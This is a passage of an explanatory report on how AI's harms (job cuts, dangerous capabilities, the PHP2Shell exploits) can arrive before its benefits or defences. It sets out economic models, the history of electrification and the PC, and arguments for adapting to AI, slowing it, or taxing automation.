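# When AI's Harms Arrive Before Its Benefits

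## Three ways that harms can come first

Artificial intelligence can harm people years before it brings the benefits or protections that would make up for the harm. An employer may cut jobs before anyone has shown that the software makes the firm more productive. A developer may release a system with a dangerous ability before researchers know how to make that ability safe. Attackers may use a new tool before defenders have fixed the security holes it can find. In this report, "the gap" means the time between the arrival of a harm and the arrival of the benefit or defence that offsets it.

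The worry predates today's models. In *The Promise and Pitfalls of AI*, Bughin and van Zeebroeck (2018) expected "short-term pain before long-term gains". They feared that if the pain fell on people already frustrated by how unequally the benefits were shared, those people would turn against technologies that might later have raised their incomes.

Economists would put part of this down to diffusion, the spread of a technology from first availability to wide and effective use. A company that has bought AI licences but changed nothing else is still at an early stage of this process. Diffusion tends to be slow for a general-purpose technology, one that people use across the whole economy and that needs other changes before it brings much benefit. Electricity is the usual example. *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), by Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, published by the Knight First Amendment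 Institute, puts AI in the same class as electricity and the internet. Measured productivity may even dip while firms reorganise around such a technology and rise only afterwards, a pattern known as the productivity J-curve.

### Jobs, safety methods and attacks

Displacement is the loss of jobs or of hiring because a machine does work that people did. It can come before any gain in productivity, and even before the machine does the work. *Companies Are Laying Off Workers Because of AI’s Potential* (Davenport and Srinivasan, 2026) drew on a survey of executives which suggested that companies were reducing headcount in anticipation of what AI might soon be able to do. Executives have reasons to prefer that explanation to weak sales, so the survey is better evidence of what they believe, or want investors to believe, than of what caused the cuts. The research firm Gartner found that 80% of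 the companies it surveyed had reduced their workforces and that the reductions had no correlation with higher returns, as Angelo (2026) reported in *AI isn’t paying off in the way companies think*. That result is what one would expect early in a J-curve, but also what one would expect if the cuts were a mistake.

The case is weaker for the economy as a whole. Lisa Cook, a governor of the US Federal Reserve, warned in *Opening Remarks for the “AI and Productivity across the Economy” Panel* (2026) that "job displacement may precede job creation", but she judged it too soon to see aggregate effects.

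Safety methods, meaning techniques for testing, training, understanding and safeguarding AI systems, can fall behind in a similar way. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), a yearly review of the field, describes more safety benchmarks, company policies and government safety institutes, but concludes that these are "not keeping pace with the speed of AI deployment". This finding is imprecise, because the two speeds have no common unit and policies and institutes are not themselves safety methods. OpenAI's cybersecurity models are a more concrete example. Krazit (2026) reports in *How the security community found the PHP flaws* that models of this kind can quickly produce exploits (working attacks) for newly discovered flaws, and that OpenAI restricts who may use its own. The restriction stops many people who would misuse the models from using them, but it doesn't change what the models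 can do. OpenAI would presumably drop the restriction if it could rely on the models to help only defenders.

The same models were involved in the clearest recent case of attack getting ahead of defence. PHP is a scripting language that, by some estimates, runs on more than 70% of websites. In early August 2026, researchers at the security firm Calif, working with an OpenAI model, found two flaws in it, soon nicknamed PHP2Shell, that could let a stranger run code on a server. A small group kept the flaws secret for about ten weeks while programmers prepared a fix that changed about 200 files and added more than 10,000 lines of code, as Pearlman (2026) recounts in *PHP2Shell*. Then, on 20 October, identification numbers for the flaws appeared on forums, and Calif accidentally published a video of its working attack. The PHP project brought the release of the fix forward to the next day.

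OpenAI says that frontier AI found the PHP2Shell flaws before attackers did (Constantin 2026, *PHP2Shell*), and that seems right. But *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches* (Arghire 2026) dates the first attempts at exploitation to 17 October, four days before ordinary website owners could install the fix, and mass activity to shortly after its release. Finding a flaw doesn't protect a server until somebody updates it, and many servers run outdated versions of PHP. A month later the PHP project patched seven more critical vulnerabilities, one of which came from an incomplete fix for PHP2Shell (Arghire 2026, *PHP Patches Seven Critical RCE Vulnerabilities*). Although the episode is good evidence about the order of events, it tells us little about the size of the harm, and by December Irei (2026), in *PHP2Shell postmortem*, was asking whether the security industry had overreacted.

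Security researchers use the term "offence–defence balance" for whether a technology helps attackers or defenders more at a given time. The definition includes time because the balance can shift. In August a capable model gave defenders a head start. Once the patch was public, anyone could compare the old code with the new to find the flaw, and a capable model could speed up that work too.

### Why harms can be quick and benefits slow

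The short essay *The Velocity Gap* calls harms "permissionless" because, unlike benefits, they don't need institutions to cooperate. One manager can close a team, one company can release a model, and one attacker can try the same exploit on every server they can reach. None of them has to persuade the people who will be harmed.

Benefits usually require many people to change what they do, and some of them can refuse. Tom's Hardware reports findings from the consultancy Mercer that executives see AI as central to future performance, while many organisations struggle to redesign work around it. Researchers writing in Fortune (2026) analysed millions of job-satisfaction reviews alongside corporate results and layoff announcements, and concluded that job cuts made in the name of AI turn employees against the technology. They also found that employee sentiment is one of the strongest predictors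 of whether a firm that uses AI becomes more productive. If they are right, the early harm delays the later benefit.

Medicine has a different obstacle. AI may well speed up drug discovery, but a new drug still has to go through clinical trials that take years. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) use this example in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, and add that too many people accept the delay without asking whether the trials could be made faster.

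Defence is slow for similar reasons. The PHP Foundation, which supports the language's development, blamed consensus-based decisions and a shortage of specialists for months of delay on one of the flaws, according to EconoTimes' *PHP Moves Security Fixes Forward After Vulnerability IDs Leak* (2026). Mihail Kirov, an engineer, writes in Tolmo's *We can now find flaws faster than anyone can fix them* that he reported two problems in exactly that part of PHP in 2024 and filed one of them as only a crash. Two years later, three independent teams turned the same defect into a working attack within six weeks. Tolmo sells security software, so it has a commercial interest in this conclusion, but Kirov's observation that the code had stayed the same while becoming easier to examine is hard to dismiss.

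Harms tend to come before benefits, but not always, and the strength of this tendency depends on who must agree to what. Vaccines and clean water, for example, did enormous good almost from the start. *The Velocity Gap* offers no evidence that AI will be worse. Its small computer model has harms growing exponentially without limit and benefits leveling off at a ceiling, so harms must eventually exceed benefits whatever institutions do. At the model's default settings, however, benefits stay above harms for about the first eighteen years, the reverse of the sequence in the essay's title.

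### What "slower" can mean

People who want AI to go slower may want different things. Some care about the order of events and want a particular safeguard in place before a particular danger. For example, a government might require companies to screen orders for synthetic DNA before cheap machines for printing it go on sale. People with this view don't much care whether the machines go on sale in five years or fifty, as long as the screening comes first.

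Others want the change to be more gradual. When a technology improves or spreads in small steps, people get warnings and have time to work on the problem once they can see roughly what it looks like. In labour markets, the same number of lost jobs does less damage when other employers have time to take people on. Michael Barr, another Federal Reserve governor, said in Reuters' *Fed's Barr* (2026) that workers would find it hard to adjust if the changes came quickly, and that the dislocation might be large.

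The third and bluntest approach is to delay the technology. This leaves more time for research, laws and habits that nobody has thought of yet, so it does not depend on choosing the right safeguard in advance. It also delays any benefits the technology would have brought.

The three are easy to confuse because they often occur together. Delaying a technology makes it more likely that a given safeguard will be ready, so people who care only about order may campaign for delay as a second-best option. But if the delay holds back the safeguard by the same amount, the order doesn't change.

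### Two examples with invented numbers

Suppose that AI costs a society 10 units a year in years 1 to 5, mostly in lost wages, and brings it 15 units a year in years 6 to 15. To compare sums in different years, we can discount them at 5%, so that 1 unit received in year *t* is worth 1/1.05^*t* today. The costs then come to about 43 and the benefits to about 91, for a net benefit of about 47.

| Invented case | Costs fall in | Benefits fall in | Gap | Total value today |
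|---|---|---|---|---|
| As above | years 1–5 | years 6–15 | 5 years | about +47 |
| Everything three years later | years 4–8 | years 9–18 | 5 years | about +41 |
| Only the benefits two years earlier | years 1–5 | years 4–13 | 3 years | about +57 |

Delaying everything shrinks costs and benefits in the same proportion and leaves the gap at five years. (If the total were negative, the same delay would improve it by bringing it nearer to zero.) Bringing the benefits forward by two years is worth about 9 and also shortens the gap. So on these numbers, a policy that speeds up retraining or the redesign of work does better than one that moves the whole schedule. This assumes that somebody knows how to speed those things up. It also leaves out any advantage of gradual change, because the cost is a flat 10 a year however suddenly the jobs disappear.

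A more serious omission is that the total of +47 doesn't show who gets it. Someone who bears the costs and retires at the end of year 5 is down 43. The people who collect the later 91 could fully compensate that person and still be 47 ahead, but nothing in the sum makes them do it. Kevin Warsh, the chair of the Federal Reserve, described a similar case in November, according to Inquisitr's *Fed Chair Kevin Warsh maps 3 AI scenarios, including job losses* (2026). In one of his scenarios, which he presented as illustrations, not forecasts, growth stays above its long-run average while automation pushes up unemployment. Cook adds that in such a boom the central bank may be unable to reduce unemployment without adding to inflation, and that education and workforce policy may suit the problem better. Barr said in the Reuters report that "no one knows the degree to which the benefits will be shared".

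For the second example, suppose that a dangerous technology arrives in year 2 and the defence against it in year 7. The hazard of a disaster is 3% a year between those dates and zero otherwise. With a constant hazard *h* over *T* years, the chance of at least one disaster is 1 − exp(−*hT*). Here *hT* is 0.03 × 5 = 0.15, so the chance is about 13.9%.

If everything is delayed by ten years, the technology arrives in year 12 and the defence in year 17, and the chance is still 13.9%. People do get ten more safe years first, which is worth something, particularly to those who are old now. If the defence alone arrives three years sooner, or the dangerous technology alone three years later, the exposure falls to two years and the chance to about 5.8%. The chance also falls, to about 7.2%, if the hazard climbs steadily from zero to 3% over the five years instead of starting at 3%.

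Much therefore depends on whether the defence can be developed independently or only after the danger appears. Economists disagree about this. Economic Policy's *Learning about potential harms from artificial intelligence* describes a model by Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman in which waiting reveals information about harms before they occur, so a slower roll-out provides real protection. Gans replies that people are unlikely to discover harms such as those from misinformation without deploying the technology. To the extent that he is right, delaying the technology also delays the knowledge needed for a defence, and the delay starts to look like the uniform one.

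### Four positions

Some people, including Kapoor and colleagues, want society to adapt. They regard a long delay before the benefits as normal for a general-purpose technology and want to use that time to reform institutions and make society more resilient. Others want AI to advance or spread more slowly than it would under market forces alone, so that harms come to light while they are still easy to correct. A third camp wants to change the order in which technologies arrive, a policy known as differential technology development. *Differential technological development* quotes Nick Bostrom's description of this policy as holding back dangerous technologies and accelerating beneficial ones, especially those that reduce existential risk. Still others want to go faster because they think cures, higher wages and defences all come from the same progress, so each year of delay is another year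 without them.

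## The view that the delay is normal and society should adapt

Electricity and the personal computer both disappointed people for years before their benefits arrived. Those who want society to adapt to AI expect it to follow the same pattern. They find this reassuring because late benefits wouldn't mean that something had gone wrong, and whatever delays the benefits should also delay many of the harms. A company that hasn't worked out how to use AI in its accounts department, for example, will struggle to replace its accountants.

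The speed of AI's effects matters a great deal to workers. In *What is really happening to jobs?*, a 2026 brief from the Stanford Institute for Economic Policy Research, Mahoney, McEntarfer and Wahal write that whether those effects take three years or 20 makes a fundamental difference to policy. As an invented example, suppose AI will eventually remove 30% of the jobs in an occupation of a million people, and 3% of the workers retire or change career each year anyway. Over 20 years, the occupation shrinks by 1.5% of its original size a year, which employers can manage by hiring less. Over three years, it shrinks by 10% a year, and roughly 210,000 people have to leave against their will. The slower change still harms some people, mostly young people who would otherwise have found a job there.

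### Forty years of waiting for the electric factory

Electric light bulbs were available by 1879, and New York and London had generating stations by 1881. In 1900, though, there was still little sign that electricity was making business more efficient, according to History News Network. A steam-powered factory ran off one huge engine. Belts carried its motion to machines on several floors, and owners had to put some machines close to the engine whether or not that suited the flow of work. The first owners to electrify replaced the steam engine with an electric one but changed nothing else, and productivity barely improved.

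Many factories then used "group drive", where each of several motors turned a shaft for a cluster of machines. The large gains came with "unit drive", which gave every machine its own motor. David and Wright (1999), in *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity*, explain that builders could then put up lighter, single-storey factories because there were no heavy overhead shafts to support. They add that managers could place machines in the order the work needed them and rearrange one department without stopping the whole plant.

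Most owners already had a working factory, and scrapping it for a better design rarely paid. BBC's *Why didn't electricity immediately change manufacturing?* suggests that some may also have found the better design hard to imagine. Paul David, the economic historian who made this episode famous, found that the gains did not appear in productivity statistics until nearly 40 years after Edison opened his first central generating station. For about three decades, output in American manufacturing grew by less than 1% a year relative to capital and labour. Between 1919 and 1929 the rate was more than 5% a year, while electricity's share of factory power rose from just over half to nearly 80%.

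The acceleration reached 13 of the 14 main industry groups, which suggests a shared cause, but electricity was not the only possible one. Mass immigration from Europe had ended, and real industrial wages after 1920 were 50 to 70% higher than a decade earlier, so employers had a new reason to use labour efficiently. Power from regional utilities had also become cheaper, and investment was booming. David and Wright attribute the surge to electrification and the changed labour market together. Ristuccia and Solomou go further, using the history of electricity to dispute the idea that a general-purpose technology must bring a lasting rise in productivity.

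So the history doesn't show that AI's benefits will arrive if people simply wait. Writing about computers in *Understanding Digital Technology's Evolution and the Path of Measured Productivity Growth*, David (2000) expected a strong recovery in productivity if workforce training kept up with the technology. But he thought that no market mechanism guaranteed this, that firms would spend heavily on approaches that failed, and that it was "foolish to adopt a passive public policy stance".

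### The productivity J-curve

Some of the disappointment may come from the way economists measure output. Suppose a firm has 100 workers who each make one unit a year. It buys AI software and takes 10 of them off production for two years to redesign its processes. Measured output falls to 90 a year. The 10 are producing new procedures and trained colleagues, but the firm's accounts don't record these as assets, so measured productivity falls by 10%. If the redesign is worth the output given up for it, true output is still 100 a year, and after two years the firm has 20 units' worth of capital that its books don't show.

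In year three the 10 workers return to production and the new procedures add 3 units a year, so measured output rises from 90 to 103. A statistician who sees the same 100 workers and the same recorded equipment will attribute the whole rise to greater efficiency. That overstates the efficiency gain, because the extra 3 units are a 15% return on the hidden capital. At that rate the firm needs nearly seven years to recover the 20 units it gave up, so even a successful reorganisation can look like a mistake for most of a decade.

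Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson (2018), in *The Productivity J-Curve*, worked out how large this error would be for a whole economy. With a single kind of capital, their formula is:

true growth − measured growth = (λ/z − 1) × (zI/Y) × (gI − gK)

The left side refers to growth in total factor productivity, which is output relative to the capital and labour used to produce it. On the right, *z* is the market price of equipment, and λ is what that equipment is worth to a firm once it is running, including the hidden work of setting it up. The first factor is therefore the hidden investment per dollar of visible investment. The second is visible investment as a share of output, and the third is the growth rate of investment minus the growth rate of the capital stock.

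Suppose that firms spend 2% of output on AI equipment and do another two dollars' worth of hidden work for each dollar spent, so that λ/z is 3. If investment grows by 30% a year while the stock of capital grows by 10%, the error is 2 × 0.02 × 0.20, and official figures understate productivity growth by 0.8 percentage points. If investment later stops growing while the stock still grows by 10%, official figures overstate productivity growth by 0.4 points. Once investment and capital grow at the same rate, the error disappears, even though firms still do hidden work.

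When Brynjolfsson and colleagues applied a version of this to American data on computer hardware and software, they estimated that productivity was 11.3% above the official level at the end of 2004 and 15.9% above it at the end of 2017. They found that AI's effects were small but growing. Hidden AI investment could explain the whole slowdown in US growth after 2010 only if it came to about $107 billion a year, or 2.7 to 4.1 times what firms visibly spent on AI in 2016. They called that ratio "not implausible", because earlier research on computers had found even more hidden value per dollar.

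The method has a weakness that matters more now than it did in 2018. It estimates hidden capital from share prices and assumes that investors value companies correctly. If investors are paying too much for companies that use AI, the estimate will include capital that doesn't exist.

The J-curve also doesn't show who has to wait for the benefits. Brynjolfsson and colleagues mention "Engels' Pause", a period of about half a century in the British industrial revolution when industry advanced but wages stagnated. *The pause before the gale*, a pro-growth newsletter essay from 2026, describes the next few years of AI as a milder version of that pause that leads to something better. That may be right about the economy, but half a century is longer than a working life, and many people who lived through the start of Engels' Pause never saw the gains that followed.

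### The lag of the personal computer

In 1987 the economist Robert Solow remarked that the computer age was visible everywhere except in the productivity statistics. Elsie Peng of Goldman Sachs has since tried to date the delay by comparing industries. *Goldman economist offers a reality check on AI adoption* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports her results from July. The last column below adds 41 years to her dates, assuming that ChatGPT's launch in 2022 corresponds to the PC's in 1981.

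| Years after launch | Effect of the PC on productivity | Same point for AI |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 4 | modest drag | 2023–2026 |
| 5 to about 8 | roughly flat | 2027–2030 |
| about 8 | first statistically significant gains | 2030 |
| 12 | peak effect, about 0.6 percentage points | 2034 |
| 15 | boom visible in economy-wide data | 2037 |

Goldman gives three reasons for the lag. Chips and telecoms equipment stayed expensive through the 1980s. Some uses, above all the internet, were worth little until many people had adopted them. The largest obstacle was reorganisation. Each dollar of hardware needed at least $1.70 of spending on software, data systems and new ways of working, and firms didn't step up the reorganising until the mid-1990s. The industries that put most into redesigning work gained most, and they were not always the earliest buyers. This time, hardware spending is rising faster,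 while spending on reorganisation appears to be rising more slowly, although official statistics may miss some of it.

The dates in the table are less reliable than the mechanism. Electricity took about 40 years and the PC about 15, so there is no standard delay, and the starting date for AI is a choice. Corporate AI investment was already in the tens of billions of dollars in 2016, according to Brynjolfsson and colleagues. Counting from that year, the first significant gains were due in 2024.

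### AI as a normal technology

Narayanan and Kapoor's essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute uses this history to make the fullest version of the argument. They separate diffusion from three earlier steps that people often confuse with it. Invention produces new methods, such as the language model. Innovation turns a method into a product. Adoption is one person's or one firm's decision to use it. Invention can advance quickly while the other three move slowly, and Narayanan and Kapoor think that both benefits and risks come mainly from deployment. Faster progress in the laboratory therefore doesn't lead directly to faster change outside it.

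Proponents of this view expect AI to spread most slowly where mistakes are most serious. A sepsis prediction tool from the medical software company Epic looked accurate in the company's own tests, then missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. It relied partly on whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so some of its predictions depended on doctors having already recognized sepsis. Episodes like this make hospitals and regulators cautious. Similarly, self-driving cars took more than two decades to develop because developers could only collect experience on real roads as fast as safety allowed.

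This view is compatible with rapid improvement in AI. After GPT-5 disappointed some people in 2025 and interest in the essay surged, *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* told new converts that they might not have understood the thesis. In their November 2026 essay, Kapoor and colleagues expect capabilities to keep improving quickly. Evidence that hospitals, banks and power companies were reorganising around AI within a year or two would therefore count against their view, but a new record on a mathematics test would not.

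Such evidence may be starting to appear. Narayanan and Kapoor wrote in 2025 that they had seen no rapid adoption of AI in consequential tasks, and called the adoption rate a key thing to watch. In *Load-Bearing*, Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky (2026) judge that AI is "rapidly becoming integral" to critical infrastructure in the United States, and that adoption is growing faster than the ability to guard against the risks. "Rapidly" is imprecise, and an electricity company that uses AI to draft reports has taken on less risk than one that uses it to balance the grid. But if their judgement holds for tasks like balancing the grid, safety concerns are slowing adoption less than Narayanan and Kapoor expected.

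The reply *AI is Not Normal Technology* suggests that the original essay is popular mainly because people want it to be true. This is probably true of some readers, but it isn't an argument against the essay.

### What adapting would involve

Kapoor and colleagues place their view on a chart of how seriously people take AI's power to transform society and how seriously they take the obstacles in its way. They put many AI executives in the corner for people who expect superintelligence to overcome the obstacles. They put some of the industry's fiercest critics there too, because people who think only a slowdown in capabilities can keep society safe also treat institutions as too weak to matter. In the opposite corner are people who want to protect existing professions and rules from AI. Kapoor and colleagues take both the technology and the obstacles seriously, and call resilience the most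 neglected defence against the risks.

Resilience here means the capacity of a system to deal with harm. Narayanan and Kapoor's 2025 essay sorts the measures into four groups:

- strengthening society in general, for example its free press and its labour markets
- building the capacity to respond, through technical expertise in government and transparency from developers
- measures that help whatever AI turns out to be, such as early-warning systems, incident reporting, protection for whistleblowers and support for defenders who want to use AI
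- measures that help only if AI is a normal technology, such as openly released models, more competition and several regulators in place of one

They admit that the last group could make a superintelligent AI harder to control, and they advise pursuing it cautiously and being ready to change course. That advice is reasonable for competition policy but works badly for open models, because nobody can recall a model that thousands of people have already downloaded.

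Jamie Bernardi and colleagues offered a more general scheme in *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024). They define adaptation as reducing the harm expected from a given capability at a given level of diffusion. This definition is useful because it holds the technology fixed and focuses on what else could change. Their three kinds of measure avoid a harmful use, defend against it, or remedy the damage. In the week before an election, for example, a law might deter someone from forging a recording of a candidate, broadcasters who check recordings might refuse to air a forgery, and a trusted electoral authority might correct the record within hours. None of these measures requires control over who has the software.

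Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, argues in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025) that governments have a limited time to prepare for each new AI capability. When a leading developer first reaches one, few organisations can afford to match it, but it later becomes cheap and widespread. Toner calls the time in between an "adaptation buffer", and says governments should use it to prepare defences and not count on keeping the capability scarce for ever. If the defences are ready when the buffer runs out, the gap this report describes never opens.

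### Harms that need only one user

Slow diffusion offers little protection against a harm that one person can cause. A terrorist with a capable model doesn't have to redesign a factory or convince a regulator. In *The Destabilising Effect of Technology*, Gabe and Shimi (2026) argue more generally that people find destructive uses for a new technology sooner than constructive ones, because destroying is easier than building. Their examples, social media and junk food, support this claim poorly, because both did their damage by spreading to enormous numbers of people over many years. But these examples do show that harms that arrive slowly can still go uncorrected. Narayanan and Kapoor concede this about social media, where regulators acted late and researchers still disagree about cause and effect.

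For harms that need only one user, people who hold this view would move the defence away from the model. A model asked to write a persuasive email can't tell whether it is for marketing or for phishing, the use of deceptive messages to steal passwords. An email filter, a browser warning or a trained employee can still stop the attack. For biological weapons, they would put checks on the purchase of materials and equipment. They also want defenders to have powerful AI, so that they can find weaknesses in their own systems before attackers do.

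This is good advice about where to build defences, but it doesn't show that the defences will arrive in time. Filters, screening rules and software updates have to spread through thousands of organisations, with the delays that Narayanan and Kapoor describe. Electric motors took decades to spread, so there is little reason to expect safeguards to take only months. In the PHP2Shell case, many servers went on running the old code even though a fix existed. Slow diffusion is reassuring about jobs, but it is a reason to worry about attacks by a single user, because it delays the defence without delaying the attacker.

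Job losses can also come before firms reorganise around AI, though the need to reorganise still limits them somewhat. Executives can cut jobs before the software works, as the survey by Davenport and Srinivasan suggested. A firm that does this without reorganising should eventually notice that the work isn't getting done, but the people it dismissed may not get their jobs back.

### Faster and cheaper than the computer

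AI may also be spreading too quickly for the comparison with earlier technologies to hold. By August 2024, within two years of the first mass-market product, 40% of American adults had used generative AI. Personal computers had reached only 20% after three years. Narayanan and Kapoor answer that the comparison leaves out how much people used AI. Most used it so little that it accounted for between 0.5% and 3.5% of working time, and trying a chatbot costs far less than buying a PC did.

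Newer figures can support either side. According to SIEPR, the Census Bureau's survey finds that about 20% of American firms use AI, while a survey of households finds that more than 40% of employed people use it at work. More than half of the payments company Ramp's clients pay for AI, but those clients skew towards technology firms. Larger firms are more likely to use AI, so weighting firms by number of employees narrows the gap between the figures. All the measures are rising quickly, though the Census Bureau's trend is hard to read because it widened its question in November 2025. Most firms that use AI confine it to one or two functions or use it only occasionally, and few have gone beyond pilot projects. Access to AI has clearly spread faster than access to the PC did, but firms have hardly begun the kind of reorganisation that produced the PC's gains.

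Prices are also falling very fast. According to Stanford HAI's AI Index for 2025, the price developers charged for a model about as good as GPT-3.5, the model behind the first ChatGPT, fell from $20 per million tokens (words or pieces of words) in November 2022 to 7 cents in October 2024. That is roughly a 19-fold fall each year. Lower prices remove the first of Goldman's three causes of delay, but not the largest. If computer hardware had been free, firms would still have had to spend the $1.70 of every $2.70 that went on software, data systems and reorganisation. The economic case for the adaptation view therefore holds up fairly well despite falling prices.

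This view does less well on misuse, because the adaptation buffer, the time defenders have before attackers can afford a dangerous capability, depends on price. If the capability costs *C* to use at first, attackers can afford *c*, and the price falls by a factor of *r* each year, the buffer lasts ln(*C*/*c*)/ln(*r*) years. If it costs $1 million at first, attackers can pay $1,000, and the price halves each year, defenders have about ten years. If the price falls 19-fold each year, they have about two years and four months. Chatbot prices are only a rough guide to the price of, say, designing a pathogen, which also takes laboratory work. Still, two or three years is a short time for institutions to adapt, given that they needed decades to absorb the electric motor.

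Cheap AI helps defenders too. A government could also shorten its own delays by stockpiling supplies, writing emergency rules in advance and paying for updates to neglected software. The other way to gain time is to lengthen the buffer by keeping a capability scarce or expensive for a while. Kapoor and colleagues accept that slowing the pace of change "can buy valuable time", but they object to preserving the status quo as a goal in itself.

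## The view that AI should be slowed down

Some people would make slowing AI down the main policy, even if they were sure that AI would do good in the end. Economists call this gradualism, which means letting a technology spread more slowly than it would if left to the market.

There are two largely separate arguments for slowing AI down. The first is that displaced workers need time to find other work, which is a reason to tax automation temporarily. The second is that nobody knows how dangerous AI will turn out to be, so society should learn more before it does anything irreversible. This is a reason to limit how fast companies may scale AI up.

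### Workers who can't borrow against their next job

The usual economic case for taxing automation is about fairness. The tax helps displaced workers, who are poorer than other people, but makes the economy smaller. Beraja and Zorzi (2024) argue in *Inefficient Automation* that firms automate faster than is efficient, so even a government with no interest in equality should slow automation.

Their basic model has two occupations, and firms can automate only one of them. Automation lowers wages in that occupation and raises them in the other, because the two kinds of work complement each other. The workers whose pay has fallen would like to switch, but chances to do so come at random. Some of those who switch go through unemployment or retraining first, and all are permanently less productive in the new job because some of their old skills are useless there. A displaced worker's income therefore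 drops sharply and then partly recovers.

Someone who expects to earn more in five years would normally borrow to get by until then. Research that Beraja and Zorzi cite finds that people who lose their jobs try this but often can't borrow enough. Few of them have shares to sell either, since the richest tenth of American households own close to 90% of company shares. So they have to cut their spending at once, and an extra dollar is worth far more to them now than it will be later.

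Firms ignore a displaced worker's greater need for money now. They compare present costs with future profits at the market interest rate, which reflects the patience of people who aren't short of money. In an invented example, one more machine lowers a displaced worker's income by $100 this year and raises it by $105 next year, which breaks even at an interest rate of 5%. But suppose she can spend only $80 a day this year and $100 a day next year. If the value of an extra dollar is inversely proportional to what a person spends, as in Beraja and Zorzi's calibration, a dollar this year is worth $1.25 next year to her. The later $105 then makes up for only $84 of the $100 she lost.

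In the full model, automation also makes displaced workers poorer over their whole lives. Beraja and Zorzi set that loss aside by weighting people's welfare so that the government has no reason to redistribute. They still find that the government should tax automation while workers are changing occupations and stop once those workers have settled, because by then nobody needs to borrow. They also prove that when borrowing limits bind, some combination of less automation and less switching between occupations nearly always makes displaced workers better off and leaves everyone else no worse off. Other workers lose from the reduced automation but gain from having fewer newcomers compete for their jobs.

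The result depends on both obstacles, slow job changes and limited borrowing. If people could change jobs instantly, they would have no reason to borrow because their loss would be permanent, and if they could borrow freely, the timing of their income wouldn't matter. A government also wouldn't need to tax machines if it could send each displaced worker the right sum at the right moment, but it would have to know how much each had lost to automation.

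### How much slower, and for how much gain

To estimate the size of the effect, Beraja and Zorzi built a richer model with savings, unemployment benefits, income taxes and new generations of workers, and fitted it to the American economy from 1980. At the start, 56% of workers in the model are in routine occupations. About 10% of workers change occupation each year, and those who switch lose 18% of their productivity. Automation gets halfway to its final level in 16 years if investment in it is untaxed, and in 22 years under the best tax. That tax starts at about 5%, peaks at 6.5 to 7% after a decade and is close to zero by year 25.

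Workers in the automated occupations gain the equivalent of a permanent 0.80% rise in consumption. Other workers lose 0.19% and later generations lose 0.08%, because the government in this version can't control how many people switch occupations. Society as a whole gains 0.20%. The working paper version of *Inefficient Automation* (Beraja and Zorzi, 2022) had reported an overall gain of 4%, twenty times as much, so estimates of this kind evidently depend a great deal on how economists build the model.

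The policy closes more than half of the welfare gap between displaced workers and everyone else. Achieving the same with wage supplements would cost about $19,000 per affected worker, or $1.1 trillion in total. That is about 40 times the long-run value of the American programme for workers who lose their jobs to imports.

It is hard to say whether the gain from slowing down would be larger or smaller for AI. Beraja and Zorzi point out that language software tends to affect better-paid people, who can borrow more easily, and this weakens their argument. But they also found larger gains when the wage gap between occupations widened faster than it did after 1980, and AI may well widen it faster.

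### Why the taxes should end

Two other models support similar taxes on grounds of fairness. Lehr and Restrepo (2024), in *Optimal Gradualism*, estimate that Americans in automated routine jobs moved to unaffected work at a rate of only 2.7% a year. Their incomes fell by 12% between 1985 and 2000. In their model, the best policy would have been a tax on automation of 7.5 to 10% from 1985 to 1995, falling to about 1% by 2020. The tax holds up wages in the affected jobs, so it helps only the people who still have them. As they leave, it helps fewer people but still distorts production. It may also encourage people to stay in those jobs, which is another reason to remove it sooner.

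Taxing the use of a technology differs from slowing its progress because the tax raises revenue. Suppose AI does a task for $100 that would cost $120 if a person did it. With a $5 tax, the firm pays $105 and the government has $5 to give back to the public. If slower research had left the cost of AI at $105, the firm would pay the same price and the effect on wages would be the same, but there would be no $5 to give back. The tax is wasteful only where AI would have saved less than $5 and the firm goes back to using a person. Lehr and Restrepo estimate that slower progress would have brought no gain, even if the government had never taxed automation. In their model, once the best taxes are in place, faster progress always makes society better off. Their reasoning supports slowing the spread of AI through workplaces, but not slowing AI research.

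Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2017), in *Should Robots be Taxed?*, give a different reason for ending the tax. In their model, people choose between routine and non-routine work before they start their careers and can't switch afterwards. The government can see what people earn but not which kind of work they do, so it can't set income tax by type of work. A tax on robots helps by narrowing the wage gap between routine and non-routine workers. But young people can still choose, and the government wants them to choose work that robots can't do. It should therefore tax robots at 7% in the first decade, 3% in the second and 1% in the third, and then stop, because by then the people who chose their work before they could take robots into account have retired.

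This plan has a credibility problem. In thirty years there will be another group of routine workers who can't switch jobs, and the government will be tempted to tax robots again to help them. If young people expect that, they have less reason to train for non-routine work.

### A queue for retraining

In all of these models, a worker's chance of moving doesn't depend on how many others are trying to move. Levy Yeyati (2026), in *Too fast to adjust*, drops that assumption. Instructors and training places are limited, so a queue forms when displaced workers arrive faster than the system can handle. The number who complete retraining each year is

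*M* = *Z*(1 − e^(−*ρU*/*Z*))

where *U* is the number of people in the queue, *Z* is the system's capacity and *ρ* is the rate at which people would finish if there were no queue. When few people are waiting, *M* is close to *ρU* and everyone moves through at the normal rate. When many are waiting, *M* can't rise above *Z*, so each person waits longer.

Levy Yeyati compares two paths that end with the same amount of automation, about 35% of work tasks on his figures. Adoption goes from 10% to 90% of its final level in 14.6 years on the slower path and 4.4 years on the faster one. The system can retrain 2.6% of the workforce a year, which equals peak annual displacement on the slower path. On the faster path, displacement peaks at nearly 9% a year. More displaced workers then give up, for example by retiring early or claiming disability insurance, and the share who leave the labour force for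 good rises from 8% to 26%.

The faster path also brings the productivity gains sooner. To make up for the damage, AI would have to raise labour productivity by 7.2% once adoption is complete, or by 12% if free time has no value for people who stop working. Someone who expects much larger gains can accept the model and still prefer to go fast. But in these thresholds a dollar lost by a displaced worker counts the same as a dollar gained by a shareholder, and someone who gave the worker's loss more weight would set them higher.

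Governments could also expand retraining instead of slowing AI. Levy Yeyati finds that the welfare threshold rises from 3.4% to 9.0% as retraining capacity shrinks, then falls to 7.6% when capacity is so scarce that many people give up even on the slower path. Slowing down therefore does the most good where a country has a working but limited retraining system. This argument doesn't depend on workers being unable to borrow, so it also applies to well-paid office workers who need retraining.

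### Difficulties with taxing AI

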